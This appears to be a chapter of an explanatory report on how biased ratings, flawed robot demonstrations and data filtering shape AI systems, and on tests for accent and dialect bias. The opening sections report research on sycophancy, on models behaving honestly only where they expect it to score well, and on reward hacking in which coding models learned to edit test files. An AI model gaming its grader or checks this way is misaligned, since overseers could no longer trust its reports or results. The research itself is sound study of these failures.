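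In the o3 experiment, the grader was automated, and information about what it rewards changed the model's behaviour. This differs from a bias in human ratings, where raters who favour flattery give wrong scores and a model can become sycophantic just by learning which answers score well. A developer could remove all bias toward flattery from the ratings and still have a model that is honest only where it expects honesty to score well.

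The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that training on the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways.

### Remedies and where they fail

Hiring experts to catch errors does not guarantee that the model they prefer will be the safest or most accurate. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who also scored answers for accuracy and harmlessness. The clinicians' top-ranked model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings and on accuracy in 18.4%. DeepSeek-Chat, which ranked third, failed in 5.0% and 3.3%, respectively.

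Across the 12 models in the study's main table, the correlation between popularity and failures of harmlessness is close to zero, at about −0.06. A chart in the study gives −0.61, but the table's figures don't reproduce that result. The models did not all answer the same cases, so the figures are a poor guide to which model is safest. The study also had no lay raters, who may do worse than experts. But it is good evidence that raters' preferences don't measure safety just because the raters are experts.

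Scoring accuracy and liking separately would at least make such failures visible. Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing a clinician's preference in the data when they scored the rejected answer higher for accuracy or harmlessness. This fails if a confident tone also distorts the accuracy score. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers, even though they were marking errors separately from quality.

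When a computer can check an answer, the score need not depend on a rater's preferences. For example, a developer could compare the robot's reply about the tablets with the dispenser's log. Most conversation can't be checked this way, and even when a check exists, a model may learn to get around it. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that another group had trained on programming tasks scored by automatic tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. In one of them, this training raised the average effect of the grader's supposed preferences on one coding habit from 33 to 86 points.

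Written principles can help a model that judges answers favor truthful ones. When Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthfulness before the conversations that a reward model scored, the model selected more truthful answers. But principles can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading rules for various values, and the rules for social harmony included an instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

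Researchers trained a small Llama model with rules favouring 20 values that seemed likely to cause sycophancy. Its average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9%, compared with 36.9% under rules that favoured the opposite values and 37.9% under neutral rules. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions.

Developers can also subtract points for false agreement. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest deduction that stops training from increasing it. In the example of the tablets, that deduction is 0.20, which exactly cancels the raters' preference. But the program that makes the deduction has to detect that the resident is wrong, and training may reinforce answers it misjudges.

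Deducting reward for one fault can also replace it with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised a small Llama model for long answers. The answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open trivia questions, while multiple-choice scores stayed the same. The researchers reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to rule out such a substitution. They recommend measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together in the answers the model gives after the correction, because a fixed set of older answers cannot show what the training changed.

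## Robot experiments: how flawed demonstrations change learned movement

A robot that learns by copying demonstrations needs no reward model, so raters who favour flattery can't mislead it. But each movement changes what its cameras see next. A small error, like the gripper two centimetres out of place in the earlier example, can therefore put the robot in a situation that no demonstrator recorded, where it is likely to make a larger error.

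### Why small errors grow

Suppose a policy carries a cup in 100 small steps and has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step as long as the situation is familiar. If each mistake affected only one step, the robot would average 0.1 bad steps per trip. In the worst case, the first mistake puts the robot in an unfamiliar situation and every later step is bad too, which raises the average to 4.9. For a 200-step trip, the worst-case average is 18.8, almost four times as many, because a longer trip has more chances for a first mistake and more steps after it.

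Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the errors of a learner that copies an expert can grow in this way, with the square of the task's length. They proposed training in rounds, with control of the task passing gradually from the expert's policy to the learned one, and tested this on a racing game and Mario Bros. A later method, DAgger, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reaches. Having someone watch a robot's attempts and supply those corrections is expensive, so most developers still rely on recorded demonstrations alone.

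In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which rewards a policy for giving the demonstrator's action a high probability. They proved that the gap in score between learner and expert grows only in proportion to the task's length, rather than its square, if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, the policy applies one rule throughout the task, and some setting of the policy's parameters matches the demonstrator exactly. In tests on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the gap as a share of the total score did not widen as the task got longer.

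People do not act the same way every time. Foster and colleagues found that when the demonstrator's actions vary, the square law can return, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Holding a cup slightly off centre is a recoverable mistake, unlike spilling the tea. In theory, then, variation between demonstrations makes copying harder, and recordings of recovery are most useful for tasks where recovery is possible.

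### Consistent actions and varied situations

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, define the quality of demonstrations by how closely the situations a trained policy reaches match those the demonstrator reached. They prove an upper limit on the mismatch that weights each disagreement between policy and demonstrator by the number of steps left. In a 100-step task, a disagreement at the first step counts 100 times as much as the same disagreement at the last.

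Good demonstrations should therefore have action consistency, meaning that similar situations lead to similar actions. They should also have enough state diversity, meaning that they cover the situations a slightly inaccurate robot will get into. These aims can conflict because an operator with an unsteady hand visits more situations than a steady one but also records wrong actions in many of them.

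Belkhale and colleagues separated the two effects in a simulation where a program moved a robot arm to put a square nut on a peg. In some datasets, random noise disturbed the arm's motion, and the program's next action was a sound correction. In others, the noise altered the program's own actions, so the recordings contained errors. They matched the amounts of noise so that both kinds produced the same spread of situations.

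Outside disturbances helped the trained policy until they spread the data too thinly. Errors in the actions did moderate harm with 200 demonstrations and much more with 50, because a policy needs enough examples to average out random errors. A developer with a small budget might therefore get better results by nudging the robot's arm while a careful operator works than by collecting the same variety from careless operators.

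The researchers also measured recordings from a standard dataset whose creators had graded the human operators by skill. Each skill group supplied 100 demonstrations per task.

| Operators | Nut: success of trained policy | Nut: steps per demonstration | Nut: variation in actions | Can: success of trained policy | Can: steps per demonstration | Can: variation in actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
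| Better | 36% | 190 | 0.062 | 56% | 140 | 0.066 |
| Okay | 12% | 250 | 0.099 | 40% | 180 | 0.079 |
| Worse | 2% | 350 | 0.061 | 22% | 300 | 0.063 |

The measure of consistency fails here, because the worst operators had the least variation by this measure in both tasks, yet their data produced the worst policies. In the recordings, the researchers saw these operators gripping the nut in different places, which is variation that a step-by-step measure does not capture.

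Length ranks the groups correctly in both tasks, but this doesn't establish that it is a good way to filter demonstrations. The table compares only three levels of skill, and the less skilled operators may have been slow because they were clumsy, so it can't show whether a slow but careful operator's demonstrations are bad for a policy.

### Flaws in demonstrations that succeed

Robots can learn bad habits even from demonstrations that reach their goal. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, November 2026) reports how equipment and operators affect recordings and the policies trained on them. The paper links to a teleoperation site of AgiBot, the Chinese robot maker, and draws on records of more than 200,000 hours of data collection. The experiments on learning were far smaller. Two used 100 demonstrations per training mixture, and all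 used a single model, π0.5.

Part of the study examined 25 two-armed robots. The humanoids among them could reach 55% of positions in a vertical slice through the shoulder, but on average their tools could point in only 41% of the directions tested. An operator who can't bring the gripper in from the right direction has to find another way to do the task.

Controls and delays also affect the recordings. When operators used hand controllers for every part of the robot, they took a median of 35.7 seconds to pick something off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot, partly because they had to keep switching the controllers from one part to another. The median was 16.7 seconds when the headset steered the base and head and software moved the waist. In a simulation, an extra delay of 200 milliseconds increased the time people needed to reach a 2-centimetre target from about 13 to 26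 seconds, because they overshot and then corrected. Slow, jerky movement in a recording may therefore be due more to the equipment than to the operator.

Stiff controls can also produce dangerous force. In a representative recording of opening a door, the peak force was 120.5 newtons when the arm strictly followed the commanded position and 34.6 newtons when it yielded to contact. The team did not train policies on these recordings, so it is unknown how much of the extra force a robot trained on them would copy.

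#### Knowledge that the cameras miss

To test what happens when operators know more than the robot, the team placed a block outside the robot's initial view. The robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand. Operators demonstrated the task in three ways, and the team ran 30 trials of each resulting policy.

| How the operator found the block | Policy chose the correct arm | Policy picked up and placed the block |
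|---|---|---|
| Saw it directly from inside the room | 50% | 33% |
| Knew its position but saw only the robot's view | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot lean over and look first | 100% | 60% |

Random guessing would pick the correct arm half the time. In the first two cases, the operator reached left or right for a reason that was absent from the images, so the policy could not have learned which arm to use, even from more recordings of the same kind. With 30 correct choices out of 30, the true rate could still be about 90%, but that is far above chance. The improvement in the whole task is less certain. Successes rose from 12 out of 30 with operators who knew the position to 18 out of 30 with operators who searched, a difference that luck could explain.

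In a care home, an operator standing next to a resident might notice that her left hand is weak and offer the cup to her right. If the camera points at the cup, the recording shows which hand the operator chose but not why. The developer could count this resident as covered by the data, but the robot might still offer the cup to the wrong hand.

#### Badly calibrated joints

The next experiment concerned calibration errors. For example, a joint sensor with a wrong zero point might record 34° when the true angle is 30°. The team represented each action as a change in angle, so this error cancels in the recorded movement. The sensor would record a movement from 30° to 35° as 34° to 39°, which is still a change of 5°. The recorded position of the arm still contains the error.

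The researchers added such errors to recordings in which one arm hands a test tube to the other, which puts it in a rack. They trained a policy on each of four mixtures and gave each policy 30 trials.

| Training recordings | Success in the precise part of the task |
|---|---|
| 100 clean | 63.3% |
| 25 clean and 75 with errors in one direction | 66.7% |
| 100 with errors in one direction | 26.7% |
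| 100 with opposite errors that cancel on average | 20.0% |

Keeping 25 clean recordings made a difference of 40 percentage points (95% interval about 15 to 59). Errors that cancelled out on average did not help, because each recording still paired the images with the wrong joint angles. The team suspects that the policy trained on some clean data learned to rely more on the images than on the joint readings. When the tested robot was itself miscalibrated, all 30 attempts failed.

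The experiment does not show that a developer could likewise add 25 recordings from care homes to 75 from elsewhere. A wrong zero point shifts every reading of a joint by the same amount, whereas people differ in much less regular ways.

#### Detours and pauses

The team then trained four policies to move a block with one arm and then the other, varying how many of the 100 demonstrations contained pauses and detours. In the table, jerk measures how abruptly acceleration changes.

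| Share of demonstrations with detours | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path in demonstrations (m) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Wrist path of trained robot (m) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Jerk in demonstrations (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Jerk of trained robot (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Robot's time to finish (s) | 25.3 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.6 |

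Between the first and last columns, the path in the demonstrations grew by 0.215 metres and the robot's path by 0.194 metres, or about 90% as much. The robot's jerk rose only 45% as much as the demonstrators', so training smoothed out more than half of the extra roughness. When only 20% of the recordings contained detours, the robot was already 3.3 seconds slower, almost half of the slowdown at 80%.

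This result is in tension with the one about the hidden block. Leaning over to look makes a demonstration longer and slower, and a program that measures only the path can't distinguish that movement from an unnecessary detour. A filter for short paths could therefore remove the recordings that taught the robot to choose the correct arm. The team advises developers to judge demonstrations by path length, smoothness and duration, but to keep movements that gather information.

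The team acknowledges that it studied specific tasks, added some of the errors artificially, and based some results on a single training run. Retraining on the same data can produce a policy that behaves differently, and the intervals for 30 trials don't include this variation. The team also likely has a commercial interest, through AgiBot's business, in concluding that good collection equipment is worthwhile. The results on arm choice are still convincing, because no policy can base a decision on information it never receives. The experiments behind the 90% and 45% figures need to be repeated on other tasks.

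### When the camera angle decides the task

The hidden block left the policy without a cue it needed. Policies can also learn to use cues that have nothing to do with the task, which researchers call shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, the collection pooled from many laboratories. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel in simulation, all three picked up a can of Coke instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but in recordings from different laboratories.

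#### Measuring separate islands of data

Xing and colleagues suspected that Open X-Embodiment consists of narrow datasets with little in common. To measure this, they used existing vision models to turn the first image of each recording into a list of numbers. The similarity of two images is e^(−t × d²), where d is the distance between their lists and t sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical images have a similarity of 1, and very different images have one near 0. A dataset's diversity is 1 divided by the average similarity of its image pairs. If half the pairs were identical and the other half completely different, the average would be 0.5 and the diversity 2. The same calculation with pairs of images from different datasets gives the disparity between those datasets.

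By this measure, the robot datasets were far less diverse than common image collections. Even DROID, which its makers designed for variety, fell short by several orders of magnitude. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the image collections include wildlife, which a kitchen robot does not need to recognise. The lack of overlap between the robot datasets is more worrying, since only 165 of the 182,158 tasks in the pooled data appeared in more than one dataset.

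A calculation shows why this invites shortcuts. Suppose two datasets share no camera viewpoints and no tasks, and that within each one every viewpoint occurs equally with every task. The researchers measure how closely viewpoint and task are linked in the combined data with an index from 0 to 1:

link = 4 / (D + 4)

D is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two datasets, measured in bits. In each dataset, a single viewpoint or task adds 0 bits, and four equally common viewpoints or tasks add 2. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, D is 0 and the link is 1, so a policy can ignore the instruction and rely on the camera angle. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, D is 8 and the link falls to 1/3.

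Viewpoint and task can remain linked even when both datasets contain all the same viewpoints and tasks, although a limit that Xing and colleagues state for overlapping datasets implies otherwise. Suppose the first dataset uses the left camera in 90% of recordings and shows cups in 90%, while the second uses the right camera in 90% and shows plates in 90%. Every combination occurs in both datasets, but in the pooled data a policy that guesses "cup" for the left camera and "plate" for the right is correct 82% of the time. Overlap has to be reasonably balanced to remove a shortcut, so adding only a few overlapping recordings may achieve little.

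#### Breaking the link

The researchers tested the idea in simulation with three kinds of policy. Each of two training datasets paired its own range of camera angles with its own object positions, and the tests swapped the pairings. Widening the range of angles within each dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, made all three policies rely less on shortcuts. But when the team raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten and gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success in the swapped tests dropped to zero, because each of the ten viewpoints gave it a shortcut.

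They then further trained π0 on recordings from a real arm, where each of two cameras filmed only one of two tasks. Afterwards, they instructed the robot to do each task using the camera that had filmed the other. People watched the videos and gave a shortcut score of 1 if the robot ignored the instruction and did the task that camera had filmed in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

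| Training data | Shortcut score | Success in swapped tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus artificial images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object acts as a bridge because both cameras filmed the same task with it, so the camera angle no longer identified the task. The bridge also added recordings, so more data may explain some of the gain. The researchers ran about ten trials per condition. For developers who can't record anything new, the researchers tried cutting objects out of images and pasting in others. This lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real arm and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation.

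None of these tests involved people, but a person could become a cue in the same way as a camera angle. Suppose every recording with a wheelchair comes from one care home, where operators only cleared trays. In the other recordings, made in a laboratory, operators handed cups to students. If a resident in a wheelchair asked for a cup, a robot trained on both sets might take her tray away instead. To prevent this, the developer would need recordings of both tasks with both groups. Adding more wheelchairs to the tray recordings would not help, because wheelchairs would still appear only with tray clearing.

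### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

Adding demonstrations does not always improve a policy. Khazatsky and colleagues found that adding DROID's demonstrations improved theirs, but the developers of the OpenVLA model gave DROID much less weight because it hurt performance. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, cite this as a reason to score demonstrations individually. Developers can score each one by its movement, by how predictable that movement is, or by its effect on the trained robot.

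#### Scores for movement

*Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar et al., 2026), from a team at Siemens, describes a system that scores the movement in each recording from 0 to 10 and tells the operator what to change. The system measures how often the arm is close to its limits, how jerky the movement is, how often the gripper opens and closes, and how much time passes with almost no movement. Its thresholds come from recordings by experts. In a pilot study with three novices, the one who received this feedback improved faster than the others, but the sample is too small to tell whether the feedback or differences between the novices explain the result.

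#### Scores for predictability

Hejna and colleagues score predictability, using a quantity called mutual information:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

S is the situation the robot senses, and A is the action. H(A) is the variety of actions in the whole dataset, in bits. H(A | S) is the uncertainty about the action once the situation is known. The score is high when demonstrators take many different actions and each is predictable from the situation. Without the first term, a robot arm that never moves would score well because it is perfectly predictable.

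In a hypothetical set of 200 recordings of people picking up a cup, the cup is on the far left of the table in 100, and everyone uses the left hand. In the other 100, the cup is in the middle, and right-handed people use their right hand in 90 recordings while left-handed people use their left in 10. The total is 110 left-hand and 90 right-hand actions, so the entropy of the actions, H(A), is 0.99 bits. The uncertainty about which hand is used is zero when the cup is on the far left and 0.47 bits when it is in the middle, so the average, H(A | S), is 0.23 bits. The mutual information between cup position and hand is therefore 0.99 − 0.23 = 0.76 bits.

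Each recording contributes the logarithm, to base 2, of its action's probability in that situation divided by the action's overall probability:

| Cup's position | Hand used | Calculation | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Right | log₂(0.90/0.45) | 1.00 |
| Far left | Left | log₂(1/0.55) | 0.86 |
| Middle | Left | log₂(0.10/0.55) | −2.46 |

Images and arm movements do not fall into such neat categories, so the researchers' program, DemInf, compresses each situation and each short stretch of movement into a few numbers. It then estimates the contributions from the distances between nearest neighbours. It averages these contributions over a whole demonstration because some necessary moments, such as closing the gripper, are always hard to predict.

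In a simulated task of moving a can, removing the demonstrations that DemInf scored lowest raised success by over 10% compared with training on all 300. In the nut-and-peg task, DemInf was the only method tested that beat training on the full dataset. On a real arm, half of the demonstrations contained deliberate mistakes, such as dropping the object. Training on the half that DemInf kept always produced a better policy than training on a random half. When the task was putting a pen in a cup, however, training on all the demonstrations worked slightly better than filtering.

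Hejna and colleagues point out that hidden knowledge also lowers predictability. A filter of this kind might therefore remove some demonstrations in which the operator reacted to something the camera missed. This would help when the reaction is useless to the robot, but the robot would still lack the missing cue.

#### Scores for the effect on success

In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) directly estimate how each demonstration affects a robot's success, because predictable demonstrations do not always help it succeed. They train a policy on all the data, let it attempt the task, and mark each attempt +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in those attempts, they calculate how much more or less probable the action would be if one demonstration had counted slightly more in training. They add up these changes within each attempt, multiply the sum by the attempt's mark,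 and average the results across attempts. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. This calculation, known as an influence function, avoids retraining the policy once for every demonstration.

CUPID used 25 attempts by a real arm to select demonstrations, which improved success at tying a figure-of-eight knot by an average of 38%. In another task, a robot pulling a book from a shelf had learned to rely on the background colour to determine how to pull. Removing the demonstrations that CUPID identified as causes of failure raised success from 44% to 84%. Demonstrations selected for a small policy also improved π0, a large model, so π0's earlier training had not made it robust to bad demonstrations.

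The value of filtering depended on the task. For lifting a cube in simulation, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough. For the nut-and-peg task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. DemInf kept the demonstrations that people had rated highest, yet CUPID's selections usually produced policies that were as good or better. A demonstration that looks clumsy to an expert can still contain information needed to train the policy.

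Narayanan and colleagues mention two related methods. DataMIL also estimates how each recording influences learning, and prioritizes those that most improve performance on the task. Its name comes from datamodels, which predict a model's performance from the examples in its training set. SCIZOR removes single steps within a recording if they add little progress through the task or repeat what other recordings contain. It learns to predict progress without human labels. In a care home, the seconds a robot spends waiting for a resident to take hold of a cup could look like a lack of progress.

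### Whose demonstrations a filter would discard

In the 200-cup example, the ten recordings of left-handed people reaching for the middle have by far the lowest scores. Removing them would improve the dataset's mutual information from 0.76 to almost 1 bit, but would leave no recordings of anyone picking up a cup from the middle with the left hand.

The real program would probably penalise left-handed people less than this. Once the left arm has started moving, its position is part of the situation, so the rest of the reach is easy to predict. Only the first moments would score badly, and DemInf averages the score over the whole demonstration. But if a developer discards half of the data, even a small penalty can determine which recordings are kept.

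Whether slower people's demonstrations are kept depends on the filter. A limit on duration would remove them. DemInf might favour some of them, since its makers warn that it can prefer long pauses, during which the next action is easy to predict. The Siemens measure of jerk adjusts for duration and top speed, so someone who moves slowly but evenly would pass, while someone with a tremor would fail and might also open and close the gripper too often. Someone who rests between movements would score badly for stalling.

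Hejna, Agia and their colleagues grouped demonstrations by skill, deliberate mistakes or strategy, not by the demonstrator's handedness, usual speed or disability, so their experiments do not test this directly. The closest evidence comes from a task in which Agia and colleagues had a robot tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations, the robot slid the bin into place. In the others, it first picked the bin up and moved it. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable.

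A policy trained on all the recordings always slid the bin and failed every time. DemInf rated the pick-up demonstrations lower because they varied more, and the policy trained on its selection still relied on sliding. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations and removed many of them, which raised success to between 84% and 88%. A filter that favors consistency can therefore discard a minority's method even when that method is the one that works. In a care home, the discarded method could be the left-handed way of passing a cup, which a resident may need if they can only take it from that side.

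CUPID preserves such a method only if the test attempts include a situation that requires it. If 5% of residents need the cup on the other side, 25 attempts with randomly chosen residents have a 28% chance of including none of them. CUPID would then give the left-handed demonstrations no credit for helping, and the developer might delete them as useless. Filtering by success therefore shifts the concern about sampling bias from the training data to the choice of test cases.

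Some people are missing from the training data before anyone filters it. The Maniformer team measured how long operators could wear a virtual-reality headset before they felt unwell, and excluded two of the nine sessions as outliers. Discomfort had begun after three minutes in one and eight in the other. Excluding them raised the average from 15.8 minutes to 18.7. A company that plans its shifts around the higher figure will probably lose the operators who tolerate headsets least.

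Whether to filter out a shaky recording depends on whose hand is shaking. If the operator's hand shakes while steering the arm, the shaking is a fault in the recording, and the detour experiment suggests that the robot would copy part of it. But when a resident's hand shakes as she reaches for the cup, the robot has to learn to wait for it, and a filter that removes slow or irregular recordings would remove the examples it needs.

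Developers could reduce the risk by ranking each demonstrator's recordings separately, much as Apertus's developers filtered each language on its own. They could also record each demonstrator's preferred hand and give the policy this information. In the cup example, the left-handed recordings would then be fully predictable, and their contribution would rise from −2.46 to 0.86 bits. The robot would still have to be told, or work out, which side a resident needs.

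This would not be difficult to test directly. Researchers could record the same handover with left-handed and right-handed operators, and with slow and fast ones, then run several filters and count how many recordings each filter removes from each group. They would also have to test the policies trained on the filtered data with people who take the cup in either hand, because researchers cannot tell who gets worse service from the share of deleted recordings alone.

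## Tests of trained systems: who gets worse or harsher treatment

Researchers have to test a trained chatbot or robot to find out who gets worse service from it. They can count its errors for each group of users, but groups usually differ in several ways. If a care-home robot often misunderstands residents who grew up abroad, their accents may be the reason, but these residents may also sit farther from the microphone or ask for dishes whose names the robot never learned.

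### Changing one thing at a time

A paired test gives a system two inputs that differ in only one personal feature, such as the speaker's accent, and compares the outputs. Sociolinguists have used a version of it on people since the 1960s. In this "matched guise" method, listeners hear the same message in two accents or languages and rate the speaker's character.

Pairing makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose researchers play a robot 200 requests, each in two accents, and count how many it understands.

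| | Second accent understood | Second accent not understood |
|---|---|---|
| First accent understood | 171 | 9 |
| First accent not understood | 1 | 19 |

The robot understands 90% of the requests in the first accent and 86% in the second. If these figures came from two unrelated sets of 200 requests, a difference this large would arise by chance about 22% of the time. The paired test uses only the ten requests that the robot understood in one accent but not the other. In nine of those, it understood the first accent. If accent made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

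Changing just one feature is hard. Two speakers with different accents also have different voices, so researchers often use computer-generated speech, but the generator may imitate some accents better than others. For *CodecMOS-Accent*, a 2026 benchmark, people rated real and generated speech in several English accents. They rated speakers who shared their accent as more natural than others when the ratings included generated speech, but not when they covered only real recordings. The researchers suspect that most of the generators suit American listeners because they learned mainly from American English. Researchers who use such voices in a paired test could mistake a badly imitated accent for one that the robot understands badly.

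*Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam, 2026) tested speech recognisers that use both sound and video, including versions of Google's Gemini, by pairing the same recordings with different faces. The first version of the paper reports that accuracy fell by up to 4.05 words in 100. Accent and voice can't explain the drop, because the recordings were the same, though the lips may fit the sound better on some faces than on others.

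### Worse service and harsher judgement

A trained system can give some people worse service or judge them more harshly. For example, a robot might hear "blue cap" when a resident asks for a blue cup, or it might hear her perfectly but, because of her dialect, tell the nurse that she sounds confused. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, a study of voice assistants, similarly distinguishes off-topic or low-effort replies from bias in the content of coherent ones.

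When a system works worse for some people, it can also end up treating them more harshly. The researcher Allison Koenecke told Axios for *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) that many of America's largest companies use HireVue, a hiring tool that transcribes and scores applicants' recorded answers. If the transcript is wrong, a good answer may get a poor score. HireVue's chief science officer replied that its assessments help ensure that companies judge candidates only on skills relevant to the job. That reply describes what the scoring should measure but doesn't address transcription errors.

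### Speech and dialect: who gets worse answers

The best-known study of this problem, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), led by Koenecke, tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with Black and white Americans. On average, the systems got 35 words in 100 wrong for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. Those systems are now old, so the figures are out of date, but the comparison is still a good model for later tests.

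Dialect also matters in writing. Pan, Choi and colleagues, in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, rewrote multiple-choice questions in several English dialects and found that accuracy fell by up to 20%. Three features of grammar explained most of the loss:

- "it" in place of "there", as in "It's a cup on the table"
- leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She upstairs"
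- "y'all" for the plural "you"

A developer could test for these three directly, which is more useful than knowing only that a dialect does badly.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested whether dialect lowers a model's accuracy more than other changes to the text do, using reasoning problems in standard American English and African American Language. The dialect versions lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, while typing errors, odd capital letters and translation into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. The loss from dialect was still much smaller than Pan's maximum.

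*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minority dialects of English, and that typing errors widened the gap. People who write in these dialects and often mistype, such as a resident with stiff fingers, could therefore get the worst answers.

A model can be equally polite to different speakers but give some of them less helpful answers. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested models that process speech directly, using the same requests for advice in six accents. In 88% of comparisons, the answers were judged equally respectful, but they were not equally helpful. LFM2-Audio's answers averaged 0.59 points higher in helpfulness for a southern British accent than for an eastern European one. For Qwen3-Omni, which gave the best answers overall, the largest difference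 between accents was only 0.14 points.

Most of those scores came from another language model. When it chose the best and worst answers from small sets, the results for other accents did not differ significantly from those for mainstream American. Eighteen people who ranked answers noticed clearer differences. The panel was small, but its rankings suggest that a developer who relies only on a model for grading could miss a gap that users would notice.

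How much a speaker's accent affects a model's answers depends on the task. *VIBE* (2026) used recordings of real speakers and scored how much each model's open-ended answers varied with accent. In its second collection of recordings, with 24 speakers, the average score was 8.25 for giving advice but only 1.97 for reviewing job candidates. A developer who tested only the hiring task would conclude that accent hardly mattered. The first collection showed the same pattern, and the models ranked in a similar order in both. The scores measure difference, not harm, so some of the varied advice may have been equally good.

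### Dialect and character

*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, a 2024 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested for both poor service and stereotyping across ten varieties of English. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published the same year by Hofmann and colleagues, focused on harsh judgement. The researchers gave language models text in standard American English or African American Language and asked about the writer, without mentioning race. The models were more likely to match speakers of African American Language with less prestigious jobs, and to convict them or sentence them to death in hypothetical trials.

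Training on human feedback did not remove this prejudice. Hofmann's team warned that such training could widen the difference between what a model openly says about Black people and how it judges their dialect. Testing a model only with direct questions about race could therefore give false reassurance.

Comparing these two dialects cannot show whether a model reacts to race or to social prestige. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University tried to separate race from prestige by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the comparison (Dalhousie News, *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?*, 2026). If a model marks down Pidgin but not Nigerian Standard English, prestige is the more likely reason, because most speakers of both are Black.

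Researchers wrote 260 groups of four sentences with the same meaning, each in a different dialect. Ten open models then judged the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, using words such as "reliable" and "shady". The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. The experiment produced more than half a million scores, but they all rest on the same 260 groups of sentences, so they are not independent of one another.

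Orji argues that any difference in the scores must come from the dialect, because the meaning is the same. That is true, but the model may have learned prejudices about the dialect's speakers, or it may distrust any text that looks unusual. Researchers could check which by also testing standard English with typing errors, as Yang did for accuracy. If the errors made a writer seem equally "shady", the model would not be reacting to the dialect's speakers in particular, but it would still treat them unfairly.

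The way researchers test a model also affects how much bias they find. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated tweets in the two American dialects from 1 to 5 on 12 stereotyped traits. The models showed more bias when they rated the tweets side by side than when they rated them separately. A landlord's program that ranks applicants against each other may therefore be more biased than it appears when tested on one applicant at a time.

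### When fairness measures conflict

A system that transcribes two groups' speech about equally well can still make more mistakes when it assesses one of them. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) tested systems that look for signs of cognitive impairment in speech. The speech recognisers made similar numbers of errors for monolingual and multilingual people in Britain. But the screening models wrongly flagged 28% to 37% of healthy multilingual speakers, compared with 12% to 16% of healthy monolingual ones.

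Models that used features of people's language were more accurate but also more biased. When second-language speakers searched for a word, the models may have mistaken this for a symptom. The resident who slips back into Polish could be misdiagnosed this way, even if the robot transcribes her English perfectly.

A difference in false alarm rates does not always show that a system is worse at judging one group. Suppose a robot predicts which residents will fall if they walk alone. Among 1,000 residents with walking frames, 500 would fall, and among 1,000 without frames, 200 would. In each group, the robot misses 20% of those who would fall, and 80% of its warnings are correct. It still gives false alarms for 20% of the residents with frames who would not fall (100 of 500), compared with 5% of those without frames (40 of 800).

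| | With frames | Without frames |
|---|---|---|
| Would fall | 500 | 200 |
| Correct warnings | 400 | 160 |
| Missed falls | 100 | 40 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| Would not fall | 500 | 800 |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |

The share of correct warnings, called precision, is the same in both groups, and so is the miss rate. Yet a resident with a frame who would have been safe is four times as likely to have a robot follow her unnecessarily. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova described this conflict in 2017. It follows from an identity:

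false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the share of the group who would fall. If precision and miss rate are the same in both groups, the false-alarm rates can match only if p is also the same or there are no false alarms.

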